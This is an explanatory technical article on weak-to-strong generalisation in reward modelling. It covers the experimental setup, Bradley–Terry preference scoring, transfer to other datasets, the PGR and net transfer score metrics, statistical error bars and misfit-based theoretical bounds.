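# Weak-to-strong generalisation: gains on the training distribution and transfer to other distributions

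## How a strong model is trained on a weaker model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable machine learning model trains on labels from a less capable model and becomes more accurate than that model. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, study it as a small-scale version of the problem of people supervising models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the experimental setup in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), and later studies have used the same basic design.

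### The problem behind the experiment

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's responses, and training makes the kinds of response they rated highly more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell a good response from a bad one. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which a rater may have no reliable way to check for safety or for whether it follows the user's instructions. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls such raters "weak supervisors". Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) noted that the problem might soon stop being theoretical, given how much code models already write.

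An experiment in which people supervised a model whose work they could not judge would be hard to score, because they could not tell how much of that work was right. The 2023 setup avoids this by replacing the person with a small model and using an ordinary task with known answers. Researchers withhold these answers from the large model during training, then use them to grade it. The setup works with any pair of models and needs no human raters, so a run is easy to repeat.

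The large model may not do better than the small one, because training pushes it to reproduce the small model's labels, including the mistakes. If those mistakes follow a pattern that is easy to learn, the large model may learn it. But the large model may also do better because of pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. A large model that can write complicated code probably already has internal representations relevant to whether code does what someone asked for. If so, the labels only need to indicate which task to perform, not teach the model how to do it, and flawed labels may be good enough for that.

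Burns and colleagues name two ways in which the experiment could be easier than having humans supervise a superhuman model. First, a future model will probably represent human behaviour in great detail, so it could easily copy human errors, whereas today's large models may have no features suited to copying a small model's errors. Second, the large model's pretraining text already contains people performing these tasks at a human level, so the ability may be easier to elicit than a superhuman one would be. Both differences make a good result in the experiment weaker evidence about human supervisors than it appears to be.

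### Three models and one run

Each experiment compares three models. The weak supervisor is the small model whose predictions serve as training labels. The strong student is the large model trained on those labels. The strong ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels instead, to show how well it could have done. All three are pretrained models that have been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a much smaller set of examples of one task.

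Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran the procedure on several datasets in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. One run uses two of Meta's Llama models, with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and HelpSteer3, a dataset of human judgements about which of two chatbot responses is better.

1. Divide the 17,708 training examples into two halves of 8,854. Set aside the dataset's own labels (the gold labels) for the second half.
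2. Fine-tune the small model on the first half with gold labels. This gives the weak supervisor.
3. Run the weak supervisor over the second half and record its predictions. These are the weak labels.
4. Fine-tune the large model on the second half, using only the weak labels. This gives the strong student.
5. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on gold labels. This gives the strong ceiling.
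6. Test all three models against gold labels on 915 examples that none of them trained on.

The first step splits the data so that the supervisor labels only examples it has not trained on. A model usually does better on its training examples than on new ones, so a supervisor that labelled its own training data would pass many memorised gold labels on to the student. Its labels on new data have the error rate it would show in use.

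In this run, the supervisor's test accuracy was 74.0% and the ceiling's was 79.3%. The student therefore had to beat the supervisor by 5.3 points to match a strong model trained on correct labels. Many papers report the share of this gap that the student closes, called the performance gap recovered (PGR).

"Correct" here means agreeing with the dataset's annotators, and people disagree. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes another dataset that Le and colleagues use. Bai, Jones and colleagues collected it and found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled it only about 63% of the time. A student can lose accuracy on such data by judging differently from the annotators, even where its judgement is defensible.

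### Preference pairs and reward models

Each example in HelpSteer3 is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. Developers usually train reward models on such pairs. A reward model reads a prompt and one response and returns a single number, which is higher for better responses. In RLHF, developers use the reward model in place of human raters and train the assistant to produce responses that score well, so the assistant can learn the reward model's faults.

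To build one, developers typically take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a small layer that outputs one score. The labels contain no scores, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, derives it, every item has a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If the strength of an item with score *r* is *e* raised to the power *r*, this becomes

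$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. Exponentiating the scores gives strengths of about 3.32 and 1.49, so the model puts the probability that A is better at 3.32 / (3.32 + 1.49), or about 69%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Since a single score means nothing by itself, researchers test reward models on pairs of responses. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score, and guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

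With gold labels, the training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the preferred response. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the annotators preferred A and 1.17 if they preferred B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

### Hard and soft labels

A weak supervisor can pass on its prediction as a hard label, which gives only its choice (A is better), or as a soft label, which gives a probability (A is better with probability 0.69). Burns and colleagues used hard labels in their chess task, where the label was the move to which the small model gave the highest probability. They used soft labels in their reward-modelling task, where the label was the Bradley–Terry probability calculated from the small model's two scores. Le and colleagues also use soft labels. Soft labels keep some information about which labels are doubtful, because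 a supervisor that scores two responses almost equally produces a label close to 0.5.

If *q* is the supervisor's probability that A is better and *p* is the student's, the student's loss on the pair is

$$L = -\,q \log p - (1 - q)\log(1 - p)$$

This loss is smallest when *p* equals *q*. If the label is again 0.69 and A really is the better response, a student that also outputs 0.69 has a loss of 0.62. A student that outputs 0.90 is nearer the truth but has a higher loss, 0.79. The plain objective therefore penalises the student for being more certain than its supervisor, or for disagreeing with it, even when the student is right.

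A student that made the same choice as its supervisor on every test pair would have the same accuracy. To do better, the student must disagree with its supervisor more often where the supervisor is wrong than where it is right. Since 2023, researchers have tried several training methods to encourage this kind of disagreement. Some add a term to the loss, and others improve the labels before the student is trained on them.

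### Source and target distributions

All the testing so far stays within one dataset. The 915 test pairs in HelpSteer3 come from the same collection as the training pairs, with the same sorts of prompt and the same annotation rules. This is an in-distribution test because the training and test data come from the same distribution. The distribution that the student trains on is called the source. An out-of-distribution test uses a different distribution, called a target, on which the student has not trained.

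One of the targets that Le and colleagues pair with HelpSteer3 is Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness part of the data that Bai and colleagues collected. In both datasets, people chose the more helpful of two chatbot responses. The datasets differ in most other ways, as the descriptions by Bai and colleagues and in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) show.

| | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful (target) |
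|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Users' real chatbot conversations, including code and 13 languages besides English | Crowdworkers' open-ended requests for help, written for the study |
| Responses | 17 models from several developers | Mostly Anthropic models with 52 billion parameters |
| Judges | Three to five annotators per pair, with specialists for science, code and languages | The crowdworker holding the conversation |
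| Form of judgement | Graded, from "slightly better" to "much better" | One response or the other |
| Mean prompt length | 565 tokens | 162 tokens |
| Mean length of preferred response | 389 tokens | 56 tokens |

(A token is the unit of text that a language model reads, often a short word or part of a longer one.)

The two groups of judges also worked to different standards. Wang and colleagues encouraged annotators to search the internet to check claims where needed, and asked those who judged code to consider its comments and style. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. They did not expect much fact-checking, and report that crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links. A reward model that had learned from HelpSteer3 to mark down false claims might well disagree with the crowdworkers on some of those pairs, and its choices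 would be counted as wrong.

The supervisor itself transfers poorly to the new dataset. The 1-billion-parameter Llama supervisor scores 74.0% on HelpSteer3 but only 53.0% on Anthropic Helpful, barely above guessing. Le and colleagues call the test zero-shot because they use no examples from the target dataset to train the supervisor, produce the weak labels or adjust the student.

A target distribution can also differ from the training data in difficulty. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, train on easy and medium programming problems and use harder ones as the out-of-distribution test. For chat preferences, they train on HelpSteer data and test on two separate reward-model benchmarks, which is closer to what Le and colleagues do. Terminology also varies. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses "source" for the supervisor's training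 data and studies what happens when the student's training data differ from it.

A student that beats its supervisor on the HelpSteer3 test may have become a better judge of helpfulness in general, or it may have become better at predicting what HelpSteer3's annotators like in long, technical answers. Either would raise the score, so the in-distribution test cannot distinguish between them. Only the first would help much on short, casual conversations rated by different annotators. This matters because a deployed reward model has to score many kinds of conversation that its supervisor never labelled.

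On the target, we again compare the student with its supervisor on the same pairs. The student may keep its lead, do only about as well as the supervisor, or do worse. Le and colleagues found all three outcomes among students that had improved on the source, and the outcome depended on the training method as well as the pair of datasets. The experiments have to determine how far a gain on the source predicts a gain elsewhere, and which methods make it more likely to carry over.

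## Setting up and scoring a test of transfer

### Where to put the shift

A weak-to-strong experiment needs data for training the supervisor, training the student and testing. Burns and colleagues drew all three sets from the same distribution. To study a distribution shift, a researcher has to draw at least one set from a different distribution, and the choice of set determines what the experiment measures.

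In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues place the shift between the supervisor's training data and the student's. They have in mind experts who must label unfamiliar material, such as a radiologist who trained on one type of scanner and now reads images from another. In one experiment, they train a small model on Indian medical exam questions and use it to label questions from American exams. They then train a large model on those labels and test it on other American questions. Le and colleagues instead place the shift between the student's training data and the test data, so their supervisor labels the same kind of data it was trained on.

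| Study | Supervisor trains on | Student trains on | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | A | A | A |
| Jeon and colleagues | A | B | B |
| Le and colleagues | A | A | B |

(A and B stand for two different distributions.)

The two shifted designs have different problems. When the supervisor labels unfamiliar data, it makes more mistakes than usual, and the student may learn them. Jeon and colleagues tested this by corrupting ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, in 19 ways. With plain training, the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19. When only the test data changes, the labels are about as accurate as the supervisor can make them, but the student may have learned something from them that holds only for the source distribution.

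The remedies differ too. RAVEN, the method that Jeon and colleagues propose, trains the student on labels from several supervisors and learns during training how much weight to give each supervisor, because some perform much better than others on unfamiliar data. This addresses bad labels but has no obvious bearing on a student that learned from good labels and is then given new data. A good result in one design is therefore not evidence about the other. A real project could have both problems if people label unfamiliar material and the finished model is then used on a different kind of material. Neither study tests that combination.

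Comparing a shifted run with an unshifted one also requires equal amounts of training data. In one preference experiment by Jeon and colleagues, a supervisor that had learned from comparisons of helpfulness labelled comparisons of harmlessness. The plain student recovered 21.8% of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, against 23.3% when the supervisor had learned from harmlessness data. But the shifted run had three times as many training examples for the student, which Jeon and colleagues say raised its results, so the 1.5-point difference may understate the effect of the shift.

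### Six datasets and 24 transfers

The rest of this section covers the design in which only the test changes. Le and colleagues use six preference datasets, three for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. Each dataset serves in turn as the source, with the other two in its category as targets, which gives 12 source-target combinations. They run every combination with the Llama pair from the HelpSteer3 run and with a pair of Alibaba's Qwen models, in which a model with 1.7 billion parameters supervises one with 8 billion. Each training method therefore has 12 results on source tests and 24 on target tests.

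| Dataset | Basis of the labels | Pairs for training the supervisor | Mean length of preferred response (tokens) | Pairs in which the preferred response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Helpfulness* | | | | |
| Anthropic Helpful | One person's choice | 57,698 | 56 | 59% |
| HelpSteer3 | Several people's graded preferences | 8,854 | 389 | 56% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings on several criteria | 26,874 | 275 | 56% |
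| *Harmlessness* | | | | |
| Anthropic Harmless | One person's choice | 21,127 | 38 | 43% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Preference for the safer response | 13,437 | 82 | 38% |
| RAIL | Several responsible-AI criteria | 3,931 | 47 | 34% |

Le and colleagues put every source through the same steps as HelpSteer3. They also discard pairs in which both responses have the same score, since these show no preference. They train all models for three epochs (passes through the data) with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They repeat the runs with three random seeds and report mean accuracies.

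They keep target examples out of training and, by default, test the final checkpoint of each run rather than the best-scoring one. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, choosing the checkpoint by its accuracy on gold labels raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and about 15 points on language benchmarks. Anyone who used target labels to decide when to stop training, or which setting to keep, could get a similar boost and mistake it for transfer.

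The datasets differ in many ways at once, as the comparison of HelpSteer3 with Anthropic Helpful showed. If accuracy falls, we cannot tell how much of the fall is due to the length of the responses, the prompts, the judges or the judges' instructions. Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and do not attribute the losses to a single cause. To separate the causes, we would need datasets that differ in only one respect, such as the same pairs of responses judged under two sets of guidelines.

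A shift can also be larger in one direction than in the other. Jeon and colleagues define the size of a shift as the increase in a model's expected loss when it moves from the old data to the new. Accuracy can stand in for loss here. The Llama supervisor trained on HelpSteer3 loses 21 points of accuracy when it moves to Anthropic Helpful, while the one trained on Anthropic Helpful loses about 5 points when it moves to HelpSteer3, falling from 69.5% to 64.3%. This may be partly because Anthropic Helpful has more than six times as many training pairs. The amount of training data varies about fifteenfold across the six sources, which is another confound.

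The lengths in the table help interpret target scores. Always choosing the longer response would be right on about 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs, compared with 53% for the HelpSteer3 supervisor. Longer responses win more often in all three helpfulness datasets, and shorter ones win more often in all three harmlessness datasets, so a length shortcut that works on the source can also work on the target.

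### Source gain, target gain and net transfer score

Write $A_w(S, E)$ for the accuracy of the weak supervisor that learned from source $S$, measured on the test set of dataset $E$. Write $A_m(S, E)$ for the student's accuracy and $A_c(S, E)$ for the strong ceiling's. On the source, the performance gap recovered is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)}{A_c(S,S) - A_w(S,S)}$$

The top of this fraction is the source gain, and Le and colleagues also report it separately. The target gain is the same subtraction on a target dataset $T$:

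$$\text{source gain} = A_m(S,S) - A_w(S,S)$$

$$\text{target gain} = A_m(S,T) - A_w(S,T)$$

In the Llama run on HelpSteer3, the supervisor scores 74.03%, the plain student 75.74% and the ceiling 79.34%. The source gain is 1.71 points out of a possible 5.31, so PGR is 32%. On Anthropic Helpful, the supervisor scores 52.96% and the student 54.42%. The target gain is therefore 1.46 points, which means the student kept most of its lead over the supervisor.

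A student can have a higher target gain and still be less accurate, because the gain compares it with a supervisor that is also on unfamiliar data, and a poor supervisor is easy to beat. With HelpSteer3 as the source, the student scores 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, only a little above guessing, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on Anthropic Helpful's own gold labels scores 69.47%. With UltraFeedback as the source, the supervisor scores 62.14% on Anthropic Helpful and the plain student scores 62.74%. This target gain of 0.60 points is less than half the gain from HelpSteer3, yet the student is 8 points more accurate. Accuracy is therefore the better measure for choosing a reward model to use on Anthropic Helpful, while target gain shows whether students surpass their supervisors. Gains are most useful for comparing training methods on the same source and target, because every method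 then has the same supervisor and its score cancels out.

A method could also raise target accuracy by giving up accuracy on the source. Le and colleagues' net transfer score (NTS) subtracts any amount by which the student falls below its supervisor on the source:

$$\text{NTS} = \text{target gain} - \max\bigl(0,\; A_w(S,S) - A_m(S,S)\bigr)$$

For the Llama student, the second term is zero, so NTS equals the target gain, 1.46. The plain Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scores 72.68% on the source, 3.06 points below its supervisor. On UltraFeedback it beats the supervisor by 0.17 points. NTS deducts the source shortfall from this gain, giving 0.17 − 3.06 = −2.89.

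NTS applies its deduction only when the student falls below its supervisor, so it does not penalise a student that loses accuracy but stays above the supervisor. The Llama student is 3.60 points below the ceiling on HelpSteer3 without any deduction. If a new method cut the student's source accuracy from 75.74% to 74.10%, almost the entire source gain would disappear and NTS would stay the same. NTS would also rank a method with a source gain of 0.1 and a target gain of 2.0 above one with gains of 5.0 and 1.9, though few people would choose it. Reports of NTS should therefore include the source gain.

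The formula also gives a point lost on the source the same weight as a point gained on the target. Equal weighting may suit a project that expects both kinds of data equally often, but not one whose users mostly send prompts like those in the source data. NTS equals the target gain whenever the student at least matches its supervisor on the source, so a tally of how often a method ranks first on each score will count many results twice.

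### Other baselines

All these scores use the weak supervisor as the baseline. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) instead compares the student with itself before training. The student, a large model, trains on mathematics with guidance from a small model that specialises in it, and is then tested on other subjects. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student learns from guidance on its own answers. With this method, its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 38.9 to 54.4, while its score on IFBench, a test of following instructions, slipped from 26.3 to 25.9.

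This comparison can reveal damage that target gain would miss, since a student may outscore a poor supervisor on the target and still do worse there than it did before training. Le and colleagues cannot make this comparison for their reward models, because the layer that outputs the score starts untrained. But they do compare each student with strong models trained on gold labels, which helps to separate the effect of weak labels from the effect of changing dataset.

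For practical uses, the student should also be compared with a strong model trained directly on whatever gold labels are available. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) defines an outperforming ratio for this comparison. In the HelpSteer3 run, the supervisor needed 8,854 gold-labelled pairs. A developer who had those pairs could train the 8-billion-parameter model on them without producing any weak labels. If that gave a lower error, weak-to-strong training would be unnecessary, however high its PGR. This objection is weaker in alignment research, where the gold-labelled half represents knowledge that only the supervisor has.

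### When the gap is close to zero

PGR divides the student's gain over the supervisor by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so it becomes unstable when that gap is small. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Qwen supervisor scores 87.97%, the ceiling 88.05%, and a student trained with an added confidence term 89.20%. Le and colleagues report a PGR of 1,537.5% for this student, because it gained 1.23 points and the gap was only 0.08.

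Out of 1,222 test pairs, those accuracies correspond to 1,075 correct for the supervisor, 1,076 for the ceiling and 1,090 for the student. The student gained 15 pairs over the supervisor, and the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was one pair. With the student's score unchanged, PGR would have been about 750% if the ceiling had judged one more pair correctly, undefined if it had judged one fewer, and about −1,500% if it had judged two fewer.

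Le and colleagues warn that PGR can take extreme values when the gap is small, and say they include it for comparison with earlier work. Most of their Qwen results have this problem, since Qwen's ceiling is less than one point above its supervisor on four of the six sources. Llama's gaps run from 1.85 to 5.31 points. On those four sources, the large Qwen model trained on correct labels did hardly better than the small one, so the student had almost no lost ability to recover. We can still use those runs to compare how well different methods transfer, but they provide little evidence about how well a strong model overcomes weak supervision.

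Other researchers have had the same problem. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid wherever the weak model beats the ceiling, and prints a dash instead of a number. Yang, Ma and Liu (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, found that differences in PGR between their supervisors were uninformative, and used test accuracy in their main results. A single value of 1,537% would dominate the mean of a dozen ordinary ones. Burns and colleagues took the median across their language tasks, which avoids this. For most purposes it is simpler to compare gains in points, and to use PGR only where the gap between the weak model and the ceiling is well above the noise.

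### How large a difference has to be

A test set is a sample. Another 915 pairs, collected in the same way as the HelpSteer3 test, would give somewhat different accuracies for the same models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger pool of possible questions, and uses standard formulas to estimate how far a score would move from one draw to the next. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs, the standard error is

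$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 915 pairs and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 72% to 78%.

A gain is the difference between two accuracies, each with its own error. The student and the supervisor are tested on the same items, so a batch of hard pairs lowers both scores but barely changes the difference. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts the two models' results on each item before calculating the error. If the models had been tested on separate items, the error of the difference would be the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 2.0 points.

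On preference pairs this comes down to how often the two models disagree. Each pair has only two possible answers, so whenever the models disagree, exactly one of them is right. Pairs on which they agree add nothing to the difference. If $D$ is the share of pairs on which they disagree and $d$ is the difference in accuracy, the paired standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{D - d^2}{n}}$$

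With 915 pairs, the error in the measured gain is about 1.5 points if the student and supervisor disagree on 20% of them, 1.0 if they disagree on 10%, and 0.7 if they disagree on 5%. A student that closely imitates its supervisor will show small gains, but those gains can be measured more precisely.

We cannot work out the disagreement rate from the accuracies that Le and colleagues print, so we have to estimate it. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models on many tests and found that the paired error of a difference is usually about the same as the error of one model's accuracy. For HelpSteer3 that error is 1.4 points, which corresponds to disagreement on about 19% of its pairs. This is at least plausible for weak-to-strong students, because Burns and colleagues found that plain students often agreed with their supervisors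 noticeably more often than the supervisors were right. With a supervisor that is 74% accurate, this would put disagreement below 26%. However, Wang's rule comes from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang did not check it on reward models.

By this rule, neither gain in the Llama run is clearly different from zero. The source gain of 1.71 points amounts to about 16 pairs and is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. The target gain of 1.46 points amounts to about 34 of Anthropic Helpful's 2,332 pairs, or 1.4 standard errors. The PGR of 32% is just as uncertain. Even if we treat the gap of 5.31 points as exact, the 95% interval for the source gain corresponds to a PGR between about −20% and 85%. If the two models disagreed on only 5% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, the source gain would pass the usual standard, which is a good reason to publish results for each pair.

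The next table applies the same rule to all six test sets, using the accuracy of each dataset's own Llama supervisor. The fourth column gives the smallest observed difference that would be significant at the 5% level. The last column uses Miller's method for planning a test to give the smallest true difference that the test would detect 80% of the time.

| Test set | Pairs | Standard error (points) | Smallest significant difference | True difference detected 80% of the time |
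|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 2,332 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 915 | 1.45 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,728 | 1.04 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 2,298 | 0.96 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1,222 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| RAIL | 973 | 0.99 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

When each test is considered alone, a difference below about 3 points on HelpSteer3, or about 2 points on the other tests, could easily be chance. The last two columns differ because, when the true difference equals the significance threshold, the measured difference falls below it in half of all samples. Tests of this size will miss many real gains of 1 or 2 points, so a non-significant result does not show that the methods are equally good. Detecting a true difference of 2 points 80% of the time, with accuracies near 75%, would take about 3,700 pairs, which is more than any of the six test sets contains.

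These standard errors may also be too small, because the formulas assume that every test item is an independent draw. If a test set contains several pairs from the same conversation or prompt, a model that misjudges one of them is more likely to misjudge the others, so the set provides less information than the same number of independent pairs would. Miller gives a correction that groups related items. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, it made the standard error three times as large.

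### Why the printed standard deviations do not help

Le and colleagues report a standard deviation over three seeds beside every accuracy. Even an accurate standard deviation of this kind would not be enough to judge the differences between accuracies, because it measures only how much the result depends on chance in training. The test pairs stay the same across seeds. As Sida Wang points out, the spread across seeds therefore leaves out the noise from sampling the questions, and running more seeds does not reduce that noise.

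The printed standard deviations are also odd. Of the 216 values, 86 are either 0.72 or 0.77, and none is higher than 0.77. Standard deviations from only three runs should vary a great deal, and about one in ten should exceed the true value by more than half.

The accuracies also look more like the results of single runs than averages of three. Averaged over three runs on 915 pairs, the number of correct pairs should be a whole number only about a third of the time, and otherwise a fraction such as 677⅓. Yet 35 of the 36 HelpSteer3 accuracies that Le and colleagues print correspond to a whole number. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a mistake in preparing the table, but the standard deviations are not a safe basis for deciding which differences are real. The size of the test set is a better guide, though it doesn't account for random variation between training runs.

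### Many results at once

If a method had no true effect on any of the 24 targets, we would still expect about one result to pass the 5% threshold by chance. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) corrected for the same problem in a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. After the correction for the ranking's 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were no longer significant.

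The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For 24 results, this raises the required difference from about 2 standard errors to about 3, or roughly 4.5 points on HelpSteer3 and 3 points on the other tests. A reader who scans a table for the most striking transfer should use this stricter standard, but the ordinary one is enough for a single source and target chosen in advance.

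An average over all 24 transfers is more precise than a single result, but less precise than an average of 24 independent results, because the transfers share six test sets, each used four times. An unusual sample of pairs in one test set therefore affects four results at once. The standard error of the average is roughly 0.2 to 0.45 points, depending on how strongly those four results are correlated. An average difference of a tenth of a point between two training methods is too small to distinguish from sampling noise, but a difference of a full point is probably real for these six test sets.

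## Training on the weak labels as they are

Plain training fits the strong student to the weak supervisor's labels and adds nothing else to the loss. Papers often call it "naive" fine-tuning and use it as the baseline for other methods. The loss is the soft-label loss given earlier, known as cross-entropy, averaged over all training pairs. With $q$ as the supervisor's probability that response A is better and $p$ as the student's, the loss on each pair is the sum of two parts:

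$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures the uncertainty in the supervisor's label and does not depend on the student's output. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probability is from the label, and it is zero only when the two are equal. In the earlier example, where the label was 0.69 and the student's output was 0.90, entropy accounts for 0.62 of the loss of 0.79, and the other 0.17 is the KL divergence, the penalty for differing from the label.

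A student that removed this penalty on every possible pair would be a copy of its supervisor. Burns and colleagues therefore expect plain training on unlimited data to give a PGR of zero.

### Why flawed labels can be good enough

Suppose a supervisor gives hard labels, picks the better response in 74% of pairs, and makes mistakes at random, so that nothing about a pair predicts whether its label is wrong. The student minimises its loss by giving the better response a probability of 0.74 on every pair. Since this is always above 0.5, the student chooses the better response with 100% accuracy, even though its probabilities reflect the supervisor's error rate. To reach this result, the student must be able to recognise the better response and have enough data for the mistakes to average out.

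Suppose the supervisor is right except on pairs about code, where it always prefers the longer response. A student that can recognise code and length can learn this rule as easily as any other, and it will repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Real supervisors' errors are closer to this than to random noise. Burns and colleagues note that these errors depend on the example, which makes them much harder to remove.

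Much of the theory since 2023 describes the student as a filter. Li and Cai (2026) summarise this view in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, saying that the student inherits the parts of the supervisor's error that it can represent and may filter out the rest. In one example, they compare two cases in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the student can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error. A supervisor's accuracy therefore does not determine how good its student will be.

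### The first results, and growing imitation

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained students directly on weak labels, using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students beat their supervisors in almost every combination, though the margin varied widely. On 22 language benchmarks, including tasks such as sentiment and commonsense reasoning, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller. The largest students often recovered over half.

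On chess puzzles, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. Larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap. Reward modelling, the task Le and colleagues studied, gave the worst results, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Burns and colleagues concluded that students also overfitted to their supervisors' errors in the reward-modelling runs. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on gold labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of one pass through the data. Memorising particular examples cannot explain the fall, because the student had not yet seen any example twice. When the models were closer in size, accuracy typically kept rising.

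Stopping training early helps, but it is hard to know when to stop without gold labels. On the language benchmarks, choosing the stopping point by agreement with the weak labels raised PGR by only about 5 points, compared with 15 when gold labels were used. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical model of one small image network supervising another. With plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training, but further training can make it worse.

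Larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students, despite having more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to fit, at least with limited data. In their tests with artificial errors, students outperformed their labels by more when the errors were harder to imitate.

### The misfit bound

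Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions a student must improve on its supervisor by at least the amount by which the two disagree. They measure both error and disagreement by the average squared difference between two functions on a data distribution $P$:

$$d_P(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x))^2\bigr]$$

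If $g$ is the true function, $w$ the supervisor and $s$ the student, the result is

$$d_P(s,g) \;\le\; d_P(w,g) - d_P(s,w)$$

The last term, the misfit, compares the student's outputs with the supervisor's, so measuring it requires no gold labels. If the supervisor's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The student keeps its pretrained representation fixed and learns only a function on top of it, from a convex set. This means that a weighted average of any two functions in the set is also in the set, as is true of linear functions.
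- The true function is in that set.
- The student is the function in the set that disagrees least with the supervisor over the whole distribution.

Disagreeing with the supervisor helps the student here only because it leaves out some of the supervisor's error. The misfit is the part of the supervisor's predictions that no function available to the student can match. Because the true function is one of those available, that part must be error.

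The proof starts by expanding the supervisor's error:

$$d_P(w,g) = d_P(s,g) + d_P(s,w) + 2\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\bigl[(g-s)(s-w)\bigr]$$

The bound follows if the last term is not negative. If it were negative, a small step from $s$ towards $g$ would bring the student closer to $w$. The set is convex, so that step would stay inside it. Then $s$ would not be the closest function in the set to $w$, which contradicts the third condition.

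In experiments with synthetic data and molecular properties, Charikar and colleagues found that gains tracked misfit closely, but the exact inequality did not always hold. On Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, they trained one student from each of eight supervisors. Every student's error exceeded its supervisor's error minus the misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17. A second version of their theorem allows for this by adding terms for finite data and for a true function slightly outside the set. The supervisor's error minus the misfit was still useful for choosing between students, since the student with the lowest value also had the lowest true error.

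The second condition matters a great deal. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The same happened when they cut the pretraining data, because the larger network then learned a worse representation than the smaller one. Someone without gold labels sees only the disagreement, and cannot tell from it whether the student gained or lost accuracy.

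Later work relaxed the conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, but its guarantee is for a student that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. Plain training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, so the guarantee does not cover it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a convex set or for a student that can represent the true function. Its bound holds on average over training runs and adds a residual to the student's permitted error, so it does not guarantee improvement if the residual exceeds the misfit.

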